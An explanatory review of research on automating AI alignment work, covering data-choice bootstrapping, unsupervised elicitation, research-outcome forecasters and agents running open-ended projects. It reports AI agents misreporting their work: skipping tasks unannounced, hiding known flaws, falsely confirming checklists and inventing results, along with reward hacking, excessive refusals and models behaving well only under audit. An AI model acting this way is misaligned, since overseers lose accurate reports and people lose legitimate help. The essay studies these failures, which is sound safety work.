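In the main experiments, a strong model did research on much weaker ones. Bootstrapping would require the reverse, with a model that developers already trust helping to align a more capable successor. Chen and colleagues tried this on a small scale by asking Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 (a saved copy from partway through training) that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

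Treating failures one at a time would have been risky, because training against one can make another worse. The researchers therefore scored ten kinds of bad behaviour together in a single Petri audit. They used the same approach in two week-long runs on open models of 32 and 72 billion parameters, with Opus 4.8 agents as the researchers. The ordinary geometric mean did not suit these runs. The untrained models already behaved well in several categories, and failing to improve on just one of them would have reduced the whole score to zero. The researchers used this formula instead:

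score = (k / 10) × (geometric mean of the closed fractions in the k categories that improved)

A method that closes half the gap in one of the ten categories and none of it in the other nine scores 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05. A method that closes a fifth of the gap in all ten scores 0.2.

The open-model runs show why the score needed safeguards. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best acceptable method scored 21.6%. Another method scored 48.0%, but the researchers rejected it because the model had started refusing harmless requests. Of the 73 rejections in that run, 69 were for excessive refusals. The researchers also rejected methods that made a model more likely to recognise that it was being tested, since such a model might behave well only during audits. They also applied both safeguards to Opus 4.8.

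Sonnet 5 could choose only the training data, not the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 datasets. The best contained about 2,400 examples built from simple templates and public datasets, and training on it closed 65% of the gap between the early checkpoint and a perfect audit score. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%.

This result took surprisingly little data, and it shows that a model doesn't need to be more capable than its successor to find training data that improves the successor's measured behaviour. It also suggests that changing only the data can help more than the small-model experiments implied. In a side experiment on sycophancy, agents that could vary only the data for standard fine-tuning closed at most 6% of the gap, compared with 26% for agents free to change the training method. Opus 4.8 may respond better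 to good examples because it is far more capable than the small models, or because its earlier training had already taught it much of the desired behaviour.

One reason for caution is that the checkpoint had already been through supervised training on alignment-related data, so the 2,400 examples did not align a model from scratch. They may mostly have elicited behaviour the model had already learned. Anthropic describes the dataset in its summary as "roughly 15,000 times more efficient" than its production procedure. If that refers to the number of examples, the production procedure used more than 30 million. But Sonnet 5's dataset did not have to address problems outside the audit, as the production training did. Chen and colleagues state this limitation and compare the dataset only with published training recipes for other models, which used about 100 to 600 times as many examples.

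The two models were also nearly equal in ability, with Sonnet 5 scoring 156 and Opus 4.8 scoring 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. In OpenAI's 2023 experiments, the gains on some tasks shrank as the gap between the models widened, so a test with two models this close gives little idea of whether Sonnet 5 could help align a far more capable model. The Sonnet 5 experiment also had no comparison group. If Opus 4.8 had chosen the data and reached 80%, using the weaker researcher would have been a real handicap. If a random selection of public safety data had reached 60%, the researcher would hardly have mattered.

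The figures of 65% and 72% are not quite comparable either. Sonnet 5 chose its winning dataset by its score on the audit, so the 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts at the same test. In the main experiments, agents developed methods using other benchmarks, and Petri served as an independent check. Here Petri was used to choose the dataset, and the researchers report no separate held-out test of the winner. They also didn't test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer might well do before releasing a model.

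The audit's exact scope is also unclear. The researchers say it included "all ten failures", but the set-up they refer to lists ten categories that only partly match those in the main study. Deception, sycophancy and concealing uncertainty appear in both. The set-up's list adds categories such as self-harm and child safety, and leaves out power seeking, reward hacking and prompt injection. If the Opus 4.8 audit used that list, the 65% is not direct evidence about some of the failures that would matter most in an automated researcher.

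The experiment differs from weak-to-strong training in the source of supervision. Sonnet 5 acted as the researcher, not the weak supervisor, and the audit determined which of its datasets were good. Without the audit, Sonnet 5 would have had to choose among more than 50 datasets using only its own judgement. If Sonnet 4.6 was the judge, as it was in the small-model audits, then a weaker model did supervise a stronger one, but by scoring its behaviour. The result would then depend on whether Sonnet 4.6 could recognise bad behaviour in a more capable model, which the experiment did not test.

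## Training models on questions without an answer key

Claude Sonnet 5 could search for good training data because an audit scored every dataset it tried. The fourth step of Anthropic's bootstrapping proposal, training models on fuzzy research skills, has no such score. A developer could still train a model in two ways. Easy-to-hard generalisation trains it on cases that people can label, hoping it will also handle harder ones. Unsupervised elicitation uses no labels and relies on the model's answers being consistent with one another. Both methods have done well on standard benchmarks, but these lack several difficulties that a research task would probably have.

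### An algorithm for each route

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a simple form of easy-to-hard generalisation. The easy task is to judge statements that one number is larger than another, and the hard task might be to spot wrong solutions to mathematics problems. The method works as follows:

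1. Write each easy statement as two prompts, one ending in a word that affirms it and one ending in a word that denies it.
2. Run both prompts through the model and record its internal activations at the last word.
3. Subtract the average "affirm" activation from each "affirm" activation, and do the same for "deny". This removes most of the difference that comes from the final word alone.
4. Use the correct labels to train a linear probe, which is a direction w in the space of activations. The score of a statement x is s(x) = w · (a⁺ − a⁻), where a⁺ and a⁻ are its two adjusted activations. Training makes s high for true statements and low for false ones.
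5. Use the same direction to score the hard examples.

The method works if the model represents "true" in the same way for number comparisons as for the hard task.

For unsupervised elicitation, the best-known recent algorithm is Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Several of its developers, including Leike, work at Anthropic. ICM searches for a set of labels D with a high score:

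U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions)

The first term measures how well the model can predict each label yᵢ after seeing the others. It is high when the labels all follow one idea that the model recognises. The second term counts logical conflicts, such as calling two different answers to the same sum correct, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Without the second term, the search could give every example the same label, which would be perfectly predictable. The search goes like this:

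1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label the model finds most likely in view of the rest.
3. Resolve any contradictions this creates, choosing whichever consistent labels score best.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by Δ, keep it with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T shrinks during the search so that it accepts fewer and fewer bad changes.
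5. After many rounds, fine-tune the model on the labels.

A Llama model trained this way reached 77.0% accuracy on checking mathematics solutions, compared with 78.1% for one trained on correct labels. On a test of common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. On choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, ICM reached 68.0% and training on crowdworkers' labels reached 65.5%. The most relevant test for hard-to-supervise tasks was guessing which of two blog posts a man had written. Five human annotators got about 60% right, while ICM and training on correct labels both reached about 80%.

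Wen, Ankner and colleagues also trained a reward model with ICM and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained a second assistant with a reward model that had been trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the ICM assistant was better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

The researchers also built a task on which ICM should fail. They counted any poem that mentioned the sun as better, but told the model only to pick the better poem. ICM did no better than guessing, because what the model had learned about good poems didn't favour mentions of the sun. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reaches a similar theoretical conclusion, that optimising for coherence works when the pretrained model already closely approximates the process that produced the data. A developer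 can't easily check whether a model meets this condition for a skill like judging experiments.

### When another feature is easier to find than the truth

Canavan and colleagues at Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the MATS research programme argued that the usual benchmarks make both routes look better than they are. In those benchmarks, truth is the most prominent feature of the data, right and wrong examples are equally common, and every question has an answer. For each property, the team built datasets that lacked it, and they tested a range of methods on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

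Besides the easy-to-hard probe, they tested two unsupervised probes. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) looks for a direction along which a claim and its denial get opposite, confident scores. PCA takes the direction along which the pairs differ most. They also tested bootstrapped prompting, in which a model labels examples, then labels them again with its earlier labels included in the prompt. They used this method in place of ICM because earlier work had found that it produced similarly accurate labels with much less compute.

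The researchers helped the unsupervised probes by using correct answers, which a developer would not have. A direction found without labels separates claims into two groups but doesn't show which group is true, so the researchers picked whichever labeling of the groups scored better against those answers.

For the first challenge, the researchers gave the model two solutions to a school mathematics problem, one right and one wrong, and asked which was more correct. Then they added a distracting feature to one solution chosen at random. In one version, the prompt mentioned that a professor had given that solution's answer, and most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the feature was extra punctuation, and within 2 points when it was a change of tense. The researchers suspect that a professor's opinion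 is more prominent to the model than punctuation or grammar.

They found the same problem in data they had not altered in this way. LIAR is a collection of political statements labeled for factual accuracy, and the team also had labels for political leaning. Every method's answers matched leaning better than accuracy when the prompt asked about leaning, as they should, but nearly every method's answers still did so when the prompt asked about accuracy. On a set of news-site comments, most methods' answers matched toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about explicitness.

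The methods fail here because labels can be consistent without measuring accuracy. Labels for "left-wing" are as free of contradictions as labels for "accurate", and just as predictable if the model can easily recognise politics.

A model that judges research plans could fail in the same way. Suppose a developer has 100 pairs of plans and wants the model to pick the sounder plan in each pair. In 70 pairs, the sounder plan is also the better written. A model that always picks the better-written plan will be right 70 times, and it will never prefer plan A to plan B and also plan B to plan A.

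ICM could even favour these labels over the correct ones. Suppose the model, after seeing the other 99 labels, gives each writing-based label a probability of 0.95. It gives each correct label only 0.80, because soundness is harder to see. With α at 50, ICM's usual starting value, and no contradictions in either set, the scores are

writing quality: 50 × 100 × ln 0.95 ≈ −256

soundness: 50 × 100 × ln 0.80 ≈ −1,116

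The search would settle on the first set, and the developer would see a confident, consistent judge. Easy-to-hard training would help only if the easy cases separated the two qualities. If the labelled plans with obvious mistakes were also badly written, the model could learn to penalise either the mistakes or the bad writing.

Without an answer key, the developer could still rewrite each plan in a polished and a clumsy style and check whether the model's choices depend on the style. But this only tests for features that someone has thought of, and the first challenge is most serious when people don't notice the feature.

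### Rare failures and questions without answers

The second challenge is an unbalanced training set. A developer looking for malicious code will mostly have harmless code to train on, and without labels may not know the proportion. Canavan and colleagues trained each method on sets of ten-command computer sequences in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe. The malicious sequences downloaded and ran dummy malware. The researchers then measured how well each method ranked safe sequences above malicious ones.

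When 99% or 100% of the examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model because it was trained on number comparisons, so the mix of commands did not affect it. On the 8-billion-parameter model, its AUC was only 0.67, while unsupervised methods could reach 0.75 with balanced data.

The step that subtracts average activations may help explain the failures. If every training sequence is safe, the answer "not suspicious" is always true and "suspicious" is always false. Subtracting each group's average then removes what the true answers have in common, including the fact that they are true. This can't be the whole explanation, because the results on mathematics solutions only partly fit it. CCS and PCA did worse when every training example was correct, as expected, but the researchers were surprised that the methods did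 at least as well as with balanced data when every example was wrong.

The command dataset may also have been easier than real monitoring. A weaker model had written at least one step in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so differences in style could have revealed some of the answers.

For the third challenge, the team mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the opinions. The researchers measured this by the share of the overall variation in scores that came from the mathematics:

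relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²]

G and P are the scores on mathematics and politics, and μ_G and μ_P are their averages. The result is 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution, and 80% if their averages are equal but the mathematics scores are spread twice as widely.

Some methods separated right from wrong solutions with an AUC above 0.8, but every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%. If the average scores are equal, 60% means that the mathematics scores were spread only about 1.2 times as widely as the political ones. Bootstrapped prompting did well on mathematics, but its scores on politics were nearly as confident. CCS mostly separated the examples by source dataset. Its training rewards confident scores and does nothing to discourage them on a question without an answer. A model judging research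 would meet many such questions, for instance when a plan leaves out the details that decide whether the experiment is sound.

Mixing school mathematics with politics is artificial, as Canavan and colleagues acknowledge, and a real set of research questions would not divide so neatly. They also tested neither fine-tuning methods nor weak-to-strong methods, so the methods that Anthropic's agents found in April have not been tested on these challenges. At least the one with a PGR of 0.93 probably should be, because it relies on an unlabelled pattern in the strong model's activations, and that pattern could be something other than quality.

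### Ensembles and combined methods

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to combine many probes, in case the truth was one of the prominent features but not the most prominent. They took 128 or 256 directions, either random or from PCA, and added them to the ensemble one at a time. Each probe got a weight of 1 if it agreed with the ensemble so far on more than half of the examples, and −1 otherwise.

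The second was to combine the two routes, so that unsupervised training would find the concepts in the hard data and the easy labels would rule out the wrong ones. One version trained a single probe on the CCS objective and the easy labels together. Another weighted each probe in an ensemble by its AUC on the easy task, with a probe at 0.9 counting about 20 times as much as one at 0.6.

These remedies helped in some cases. Ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods whose answers followed factual accuracy more than political leaning when the prompt asked for accuracy. But no ensemble or combination exceeded 0.75 on the unbalanced commands or 60% relative confidence on the mixed questions, and one PCA ensemble weighted by the easy task was noticeably worse at the mathematics. Canavan and colleagues conclude that the remedies undo only part of the damage, but give no overall figure.

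Agreement between probes has the same weakness as agreement between answers. If most of the probes pick up writing quality, weighting them by consensus will give writing quality more influence. A developer without correct answers wouldn't notice. The researchers call such cases "silent" failures, because the first sign of trouble may be a serious mistake once the model is in use.

### Reinforcement learning from few, wrong or missing labels

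A developer might instead have a few reliable labels, or many unreliable ones, and train on them with reinforcement learning. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen et al., April 2026) tested this on mathematics, science and graph puzzles with Qwen and Llama models.

Eight training problems were enough to improve some models. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, gained 29.7 percentage points on a standard mathematics test before its reward levelled off after about 300 training steps. Llama3.2-3B-Instruct levelled off after 55 steps with a gain of 10.8 points. It had learned to answer the eight problems correctly, but its reasoning often did not support its answers.

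To test the effect of wrong labels, the researchers replaced correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept most of their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Llama models, and Qwen on the graph puzzles, got worse once half the labels were wrong. However, the researchers chose which problems to corrupt at random, and human mistakes would be more systematic.

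Training without any labels worked badly. One substitute rewarded the model for giving its own most common answer, and only the mathematics-specialised Qwen models improved with it. On science questions, Qwen2.5-3B improved for a while and then collapsed after about 500 steps, as it learned to give the same answer every time. The other substitute rewarded the model for being confident, and the models collapsed in every setting. These rewards measure consistency, which a model can raise without becoming more accurate.

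Rahman and colleagues partly solved this problem by training the base Llama model on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on 43,500 problems with written-out reasoning. After that, the model learned whether it was given only eight examples, labels that were 70% wrong, or the answer it gave most often itself. Training on the same problems with only the final solutions did not have this effect. The researchers conclude that success depends mostly on what a model has learned before reinforcement learning begins.

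The team still used correct answers throughout. It kept only worked reasoning that ended in the right answer, and chose all its reinforcement-learning problems by checking how often the model already solved them. For judging research plans, a developer would need another way to filter the reasoning and choose the problems.

### Training models to predict which research will work

Experiments eventually settle some research judgements. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas from published papers. Given a goal, two competing methods and earlier papers found by a search tool, the model had to predict which method would win on more benchmarks. Every test pair included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended.

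*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) trained much smaller models on a similar task, using public leaderboards. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge to predict which of two papers would get more citations. All three teams asked each question twice, swapping the order of the options, and counted a pair as correct only if the model chose the right option both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score about 25%.

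| Test | What decided the right answer | Pairs | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen, Si and colleagues, published ideas | Benchmark results in the papers | 1,585 | 77.0 |
| The same system, pairs that experts also judged | Benchmark results in the papers | 45 | 64.4 |
| The same system, unpublished ideas | Experiments that researchers ran | 33 | 63.6 |
| Mule and colleagues, language tasks | Leaderboard scores | 869 | 77.1 |
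| The same model, other fields | Leaderboard scores | 705 | 45.7 |
| Tong and colleagues, papers in several fields | Citation counts | 1,000 | 82.7 |

The unpublished ideas are the strongest test, because no model could have read the results. Half came from an AI agent and half from human researchers. Other researchers implemented them, spending an average of 103 hours on each. The system predicted whether each idea would beat an existing baseline, and it was right on 21 of 33. Guessing by coin flip would do at least that well about 8% of the time. If most of the ideas failed to beat the baseline, always picking the baseline would also have been right more than half the time.

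The comparison with experts is also small, covering 45 pairs. A majority vote of five experts was right on 22 of them, about chance, and the system was right on 29. Picking the best expert for each topic after the fact gave 27. These results show that predicting research outcomes is hard for people, but they don't establish how much better the system is.

The two fine-tuned forecasters were easier to train to give verdicts than to give reasons. When Wen, Si and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning first, its accuracy was 48.0% at best, slightly below that of the untrained model. Mule and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to give both, and reached 71.4% accuracy with coherent explanations. In other runs, the model stopped reasoning, repeated a few sentences to meet a minimum length, or justified its choice by saying one idea was "more recent" when it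 had no dates. Outside language tasks, the best of their trained models scored 49.1%, about three points more than GPT-5 without special training.

Here too, the system may rely on shortcuts such as good writing, but researchers can measure this because the outcomes are recorded. Wen, Si and colleagues had a language model propose features that might influence the system, such as technical detail or a focus on a specialised task, and kept 289 for testing. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when the feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it pointed to the loser. It therefore relied on these features somewhat, but was often right even when they were misleading.

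Tong and colleagues came closest to what bootstrapping would need by using a judge trained on citations as the reward for training a second model to propose research ideas. Three other language models picked the trained model's ideas over the original model's 81.5% of the time. With an untrained judge as the reward, the figure was 73.0%, so the citation data accounted for only a small part of the gain. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, and a judge trained on citations may score fashionable topics above sound experiments.

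### From pairs of ideas to whole projects

The studies of research judgement all trained on recorded outcomes, while the studies of unsupervised elicitation and easy-to-hard generalisation used tasks such as mathematics and chat, so none of them applied these methods to research judgement. A team could hide the outcomes of the published idea pairs, train a model with ICM, an easy-to-hard method or one of the April weak-to-strong methods, and then use the outcomes to measure how well it had learned. This would test the fourth step in Anthropic's proposal directly and with fairly few resources.

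Forecasting results well would still be only part of judging research. The forecasters read short summaries of methods, with the results removed. Someone judging a whole project also has to read the code, notice when a dataset leaks answers and decide whether the conclusions follow. A model that correctly predicts that method A will beat method B may be unable to tell whether the benchmark measured anything useful. Many alignment questions also have no later score that would show which prediction was right.

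A project also involves many judgements in a row. If a model made ten independent decisions and got each right 77% of the time, it would get all ten right in about 7% of projects. Not every mistake ruins a project, but one model's mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because the same blind spot could affect several decisions.

As with other reward models, a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of ideas is also weak evidence of how well it would work as a training signal. Testing this would require implementing the ideas a model produces after being trained with the judge. At 103 hours per idea, implementing one for each of the 200 papers in Tong and colleagues' main test would take more than 20,000 hours of expert work.

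## Agents tested on open-ended research

A researcher running a whole project has to choose hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle them and notice when an approach has failed. In the summer of 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents two projects of this kind, with no score to optimize. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports that the agents did all the engineering themselves, but expert reviewers rejected both of their papers.

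### Two unpublished questions

Papers written by AI are hard to test fairly. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many machine-written papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

Kirgis and colleagues used what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the main question of a paper that wasn't public yet, and the researchers who wrote it reviewed the agent's work as if it were a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewers had already spent months on the question.

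The first question, from a group that included David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, was whether a language model's "personas", its stable patterns of behaviour, can be measured and controlled by changing the model's weights. The agent had to find a way to shift chosen traits, show whether they could be shifted independently, and test the effect on a behaviour it had not trained directly. The question matters for alignment because personas affect how readily a model hacks its rewards.

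The second question came from Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and co-authors. It concerned TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions about tables of data from some labelled rows, without further training. Their accuracy can drop unnoticed when new data differ from those rows. The agent had to design an alarm that responds to harmful changes in the data and ignores harmless ones, without the correct answers for the new data. It also had to explain why the alarm suited these models better than it suited ordinary classifiers.

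The researchers gave each question to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPUs, web access and several AI tools for reviewing drafts. People intervened only to fix a software bug, extend the original five-day deadline by a day and ask for a more readable rewrite.

### How the agents worked

Both agents started well. The original authors were impressed by the literature reviews and recognised their own early ideas in the agents' hypotheses. The agents also repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to reproduce every result. Most collaborators the team surveyed beforehand expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors, but the agents got past every obstacle except the one software bug.

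The agents did much worse once their first results were disappointing. The personas agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on one method after five hours. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches and abandoned all of them within fourteen hours, after weak tests that relied mostly on artificial changes to the data. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, and never returned to the original problem.

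The agents also made poor use of criticism. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, their own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance and pointed out many of the faults that the experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. Both papers exceeded the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

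### Why the authors rejected the papers

On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 (reject) and the TabPFN paper scored 1 (strong reject).

Africa objected that the agent seemed to have picked its five traits by hand, and that its results did not hold when it added five more. The agent measured a trait mainly by counting words from a list, such as words typical of cheerful writing. Because it had trained the model on text typical of that trait, a higher count could be weak evidence about the persona. According to the paper itself, changing the model's weights also worked no better than a comparable method of steering its activations, so the new method's purpose was unclear.

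Nguyen objected mainly to the agent's conclusion. The agent had tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no internal signal would, which Nguyen called "a huge leap". The detector it recommended instead was very close to published methods. Its AUC was 0.76 on artificial changes in the data but only 0.60 on real ones.

Some of the work was still useful. The agent was right that the signals it had tested don't work, which Nguyen knew from experience. Its only mistake was to generalise beyond them. The personas agent found that training a model on the style of misaligned answers, without the harmful content, did not make it broadly misaligned. Africa considered this significant because earlier work had suggested otherwise.

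To check whether the problem was specific to Claude or the software running it, the team repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software. This agent had the opposite problem with its budget, spending the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and leaving little for testing the best one at scale or writing the paper. It found and used a dataset with a real shift, whereas the Claude agent had relied mostly on artificial shifts. However, the Codex agent's experiments were again too small, and it contributed nothing new. Kirgis and colleagues made this assessment themselves and report no score from Nguyen for the run.

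### What two cases can establish

Two cases are enough to show that agents can carry out the engineering for a research project, because one success proves that it is possible. They are far too few to estimate how often agents would fail at the research. Agents that succeeded on half of such questions would still fail both of these a quarter of the time. The twelve collaborators' median estimate of the chance of at least a weak acceptance was 30%, and at that rate both papers would be rejected about half the time. The low scores are more informative than the number of rejections, since neither paper came close to acceptance.

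The experiment also had no human comparison. The original authors had worked on their papers for months and used far more GPU time, and a skilled researcher given six days might also have written a paper that reviewers rejected. But lack of time doesn't explain the agents' results very well, because the agents left much of their budget unused and the reviewers mostly criticised the choices they made.

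The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa said in a side comment that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which would be an unfair standard for an open question. The task also required a paper, so an agent with nothing worth publishing could not say so. The core team acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could have influenced how they designed the test and read the logs.

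The results could also become outdated quickly. Opus 4.8 had written much worse papers in trial runs without extended reasoning, and the team could not test Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 because the company had deliberately limited that model's abilities in AI research.

### Overselling and stopping early

Greenblatt's April 2026 post for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes similar problems he saw as an experienced user. He had mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often in long unsupervised runs. When he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published finding and test some variations, it often skipped substantial parts of the project without saying so in its report. If he asked directly whether it had followed all his instructions, it usually admitted it hadn't.

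Another time, he had AI agents build a set of questions meant to require several steps of reasoning. The first version gave away one of the intermediate answers in the question itself. When he asked to see some examples, the model presented them neatly without mentioning the flaw, but it identified the problem as soon as he asked whether there were any issues. He also tried making agents confirm that they had completed a checklist before they could stop, and some falsely confirmed that they had.

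Greenblatt warns that his use is unusual, because he often gives models tasks that are at the limit of their abilities and hard to check with a program. He also finds it hard to tell how much of the behaviour comes from bad motives and how much from lack of skill. He guesses that training rewarded the models for appearing to succeed on tasks that were hard to grade, and he doesn't think they are pursuing a hidden plan.

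Both accounts report that agents stopped early, but they differ on how honest the agents were. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Nguyen praised the TabPFN paper's candour about its limitations. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught every case. Those instructions and the newer model may each explain part of the difference between the accounts. Greenblatt also found that models used a budget as an excuse to finish early, and the agents in the shadow evaluations all had budgets.

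### How often agents misreport their work

A more systematic test suggests that false reporting can be very common. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes a benchmark built with scientists at US Department of Energy laboratories, in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. Each scientist supplied an unpublished idea for following up their own work and a list of conditions that a good follow-up paper would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 (84%) failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

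Other measured rates are much lower. Greenblatt cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports a reward-hacking rate of about 20% on impossible tasks where the instructions clearly ruled out cheating. In Anthropic's August study of ten alignment failures, the monitor confirmed cheating in 2.4% of the agents' methods. On some kinds of very hard task, Greenblatt saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time, though he gives this as an impression and doubts that it applies widely.

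These rates measure different things, so they can't be averaged into a general figure for how honest agents are. Welleck counted papers with a discrepancy serious enough to fail the check, and a long paper has many places where one can occur. A model given an impossible task can succeed only by cheating. The August agents ran short experiments that a separate evaluator scored, so they had less opportunity to misreport a result. The rates do fit Greenblatt's observation that misreporting is worse on large tasks that a program can't check.

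### Why benchmarks may overstate ability

Most tests of AI research ability use tasks that a program can score, because such tests are easy to repeat and their results are hard to dispute. The tasks are therefore a biased sample of research work and include few fuzzy ones.

Tasks that are easy to score are also useful for training. Reinforcement learning requires a reward for each attempt, and a program that grades a benchmark can supply one. Developers can therefore give models far more practice on the kinds of task found in benchmarks than on tasks that are hard to score. An agent can also use the score while it works, trying changes and keeping those that raise it, as Anthropic's agents did in the weak-to-strong experiment.

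Suppose half the tasks in a research project can be scored, and an agent succeeds at 90% of those and 40% of the rest. Its overall success rate is 65%, but a benchmark made only of scorable tasks would show 90%. If further training raised the benchmark result to 98% without helping on the other tasks, the overall rate would rise only to 69%.

The shadow evaluations fit this explanation, since the agents did well at engineering and badly at choosing experiments. They don't prove it, because the unscorable work may simply be harder. A cleaner test would compare the same agents on scorable and unscorable tasks that take people equally long. Benchmarks can also understate ability, for example when agents get much less time or money than they would on a real project.

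The bias matters more for some kinds of research than for others. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much progress in AI depends on open-ended questions, and developers may make a lot of progress by improving things they can measure. Alignment researchers have fewer things they can measure.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the claim rests on OpenAI's own metrics.

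The company's figures show that its researchers rely heavily on agents. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. Researchers were running more experiments than ever and asking for help less often in one of the main technical support channels. From January to July, agents' success rates generally rose for tasks of several lengths.

But the agents still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's definition, since some interventions may have been quick clarifications and human interns need guidance too. Even so, the agents' success often depended on someone noticing that they needed direction, and this would probably happen more often in tasks lasting a few days.

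OpenAI's success rates may also have the same bias as benchmarks. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the company counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. This would leave out much of the work that is hardest to evaluate. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. The announcement is compatible with the two rejected papers, because an agent can be useful on well-defined tasks and still be unable to run a project.

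### A research community of agents

Agents appeared more honest in a larger experiment in the autumn of 2026. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how agents from 35 human laboratories wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks, shared them on a common server and reviewed one another's work. People chose the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit the papers. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, 32 times in all.

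Two AI judges also compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar preprints by people, without being told which were which. The Russian news report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) gives the average scores out of 10:

| Criterion | Agents' papers | Human preprints |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
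| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The high score for matching claims to evidence is hard to reconcile with the 84% of papers that failed Welleck's integrity check. The difference may be because the community kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to their source files, which would make invented results easier to catch. Most of its experiments also used small language models, so other agents could check results by rerunning the code. AI judges could also be too generous to papers written by AI, and comparing them with human judges would help settle this.

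The lower scores for novelty and significance fit the shadow evaluations better. The agents often chose familiar topics or slight variations on existing tests, and people still had to review the finished studies to identify which results deserved attention.

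## Proposals for automated reviewing

Agents can now produce studies faster than people can read them, so several proposals would have models do part of the reviewing. These proposals assume that judging research is easier than producing it.

### Whether judging research is easier than producing it

Leike (2023) defended this assumption with examples from many fields in a February talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. Computer scientists believe that some problems, such as Sudoku, have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and buyers can choose between smartphones they couldn't build. Leike conceded exceptions, for instance in cryptography, but claimed that the principle holds for academic research, including alignment research.

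The main objection is that a reviewer may miss what it could not have worked out itself. Unlike a completed Sudoku grid, which contains everything needed to check it, a paper can be wrong because of something it leaves out, such as a control experiment that nobody ran. To notice the gap, a reviewer has to think of the missing experiment, which takes much the same skill as doing the research. Leike raised a related worry that AI systems would have an incentive to write alignment proposals that look good to people but contain flaws people struggle to find.

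He answered that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to produce, the field would be in trouble anyway, because people with good ideas could not convince anyone else and would have to wait for everyone to reach them independently. This is a fair point about how ideas spread, but researchers often have years of follow-up work to help them recognise a good idea, while an automated reviewer has to decide before that work exists.

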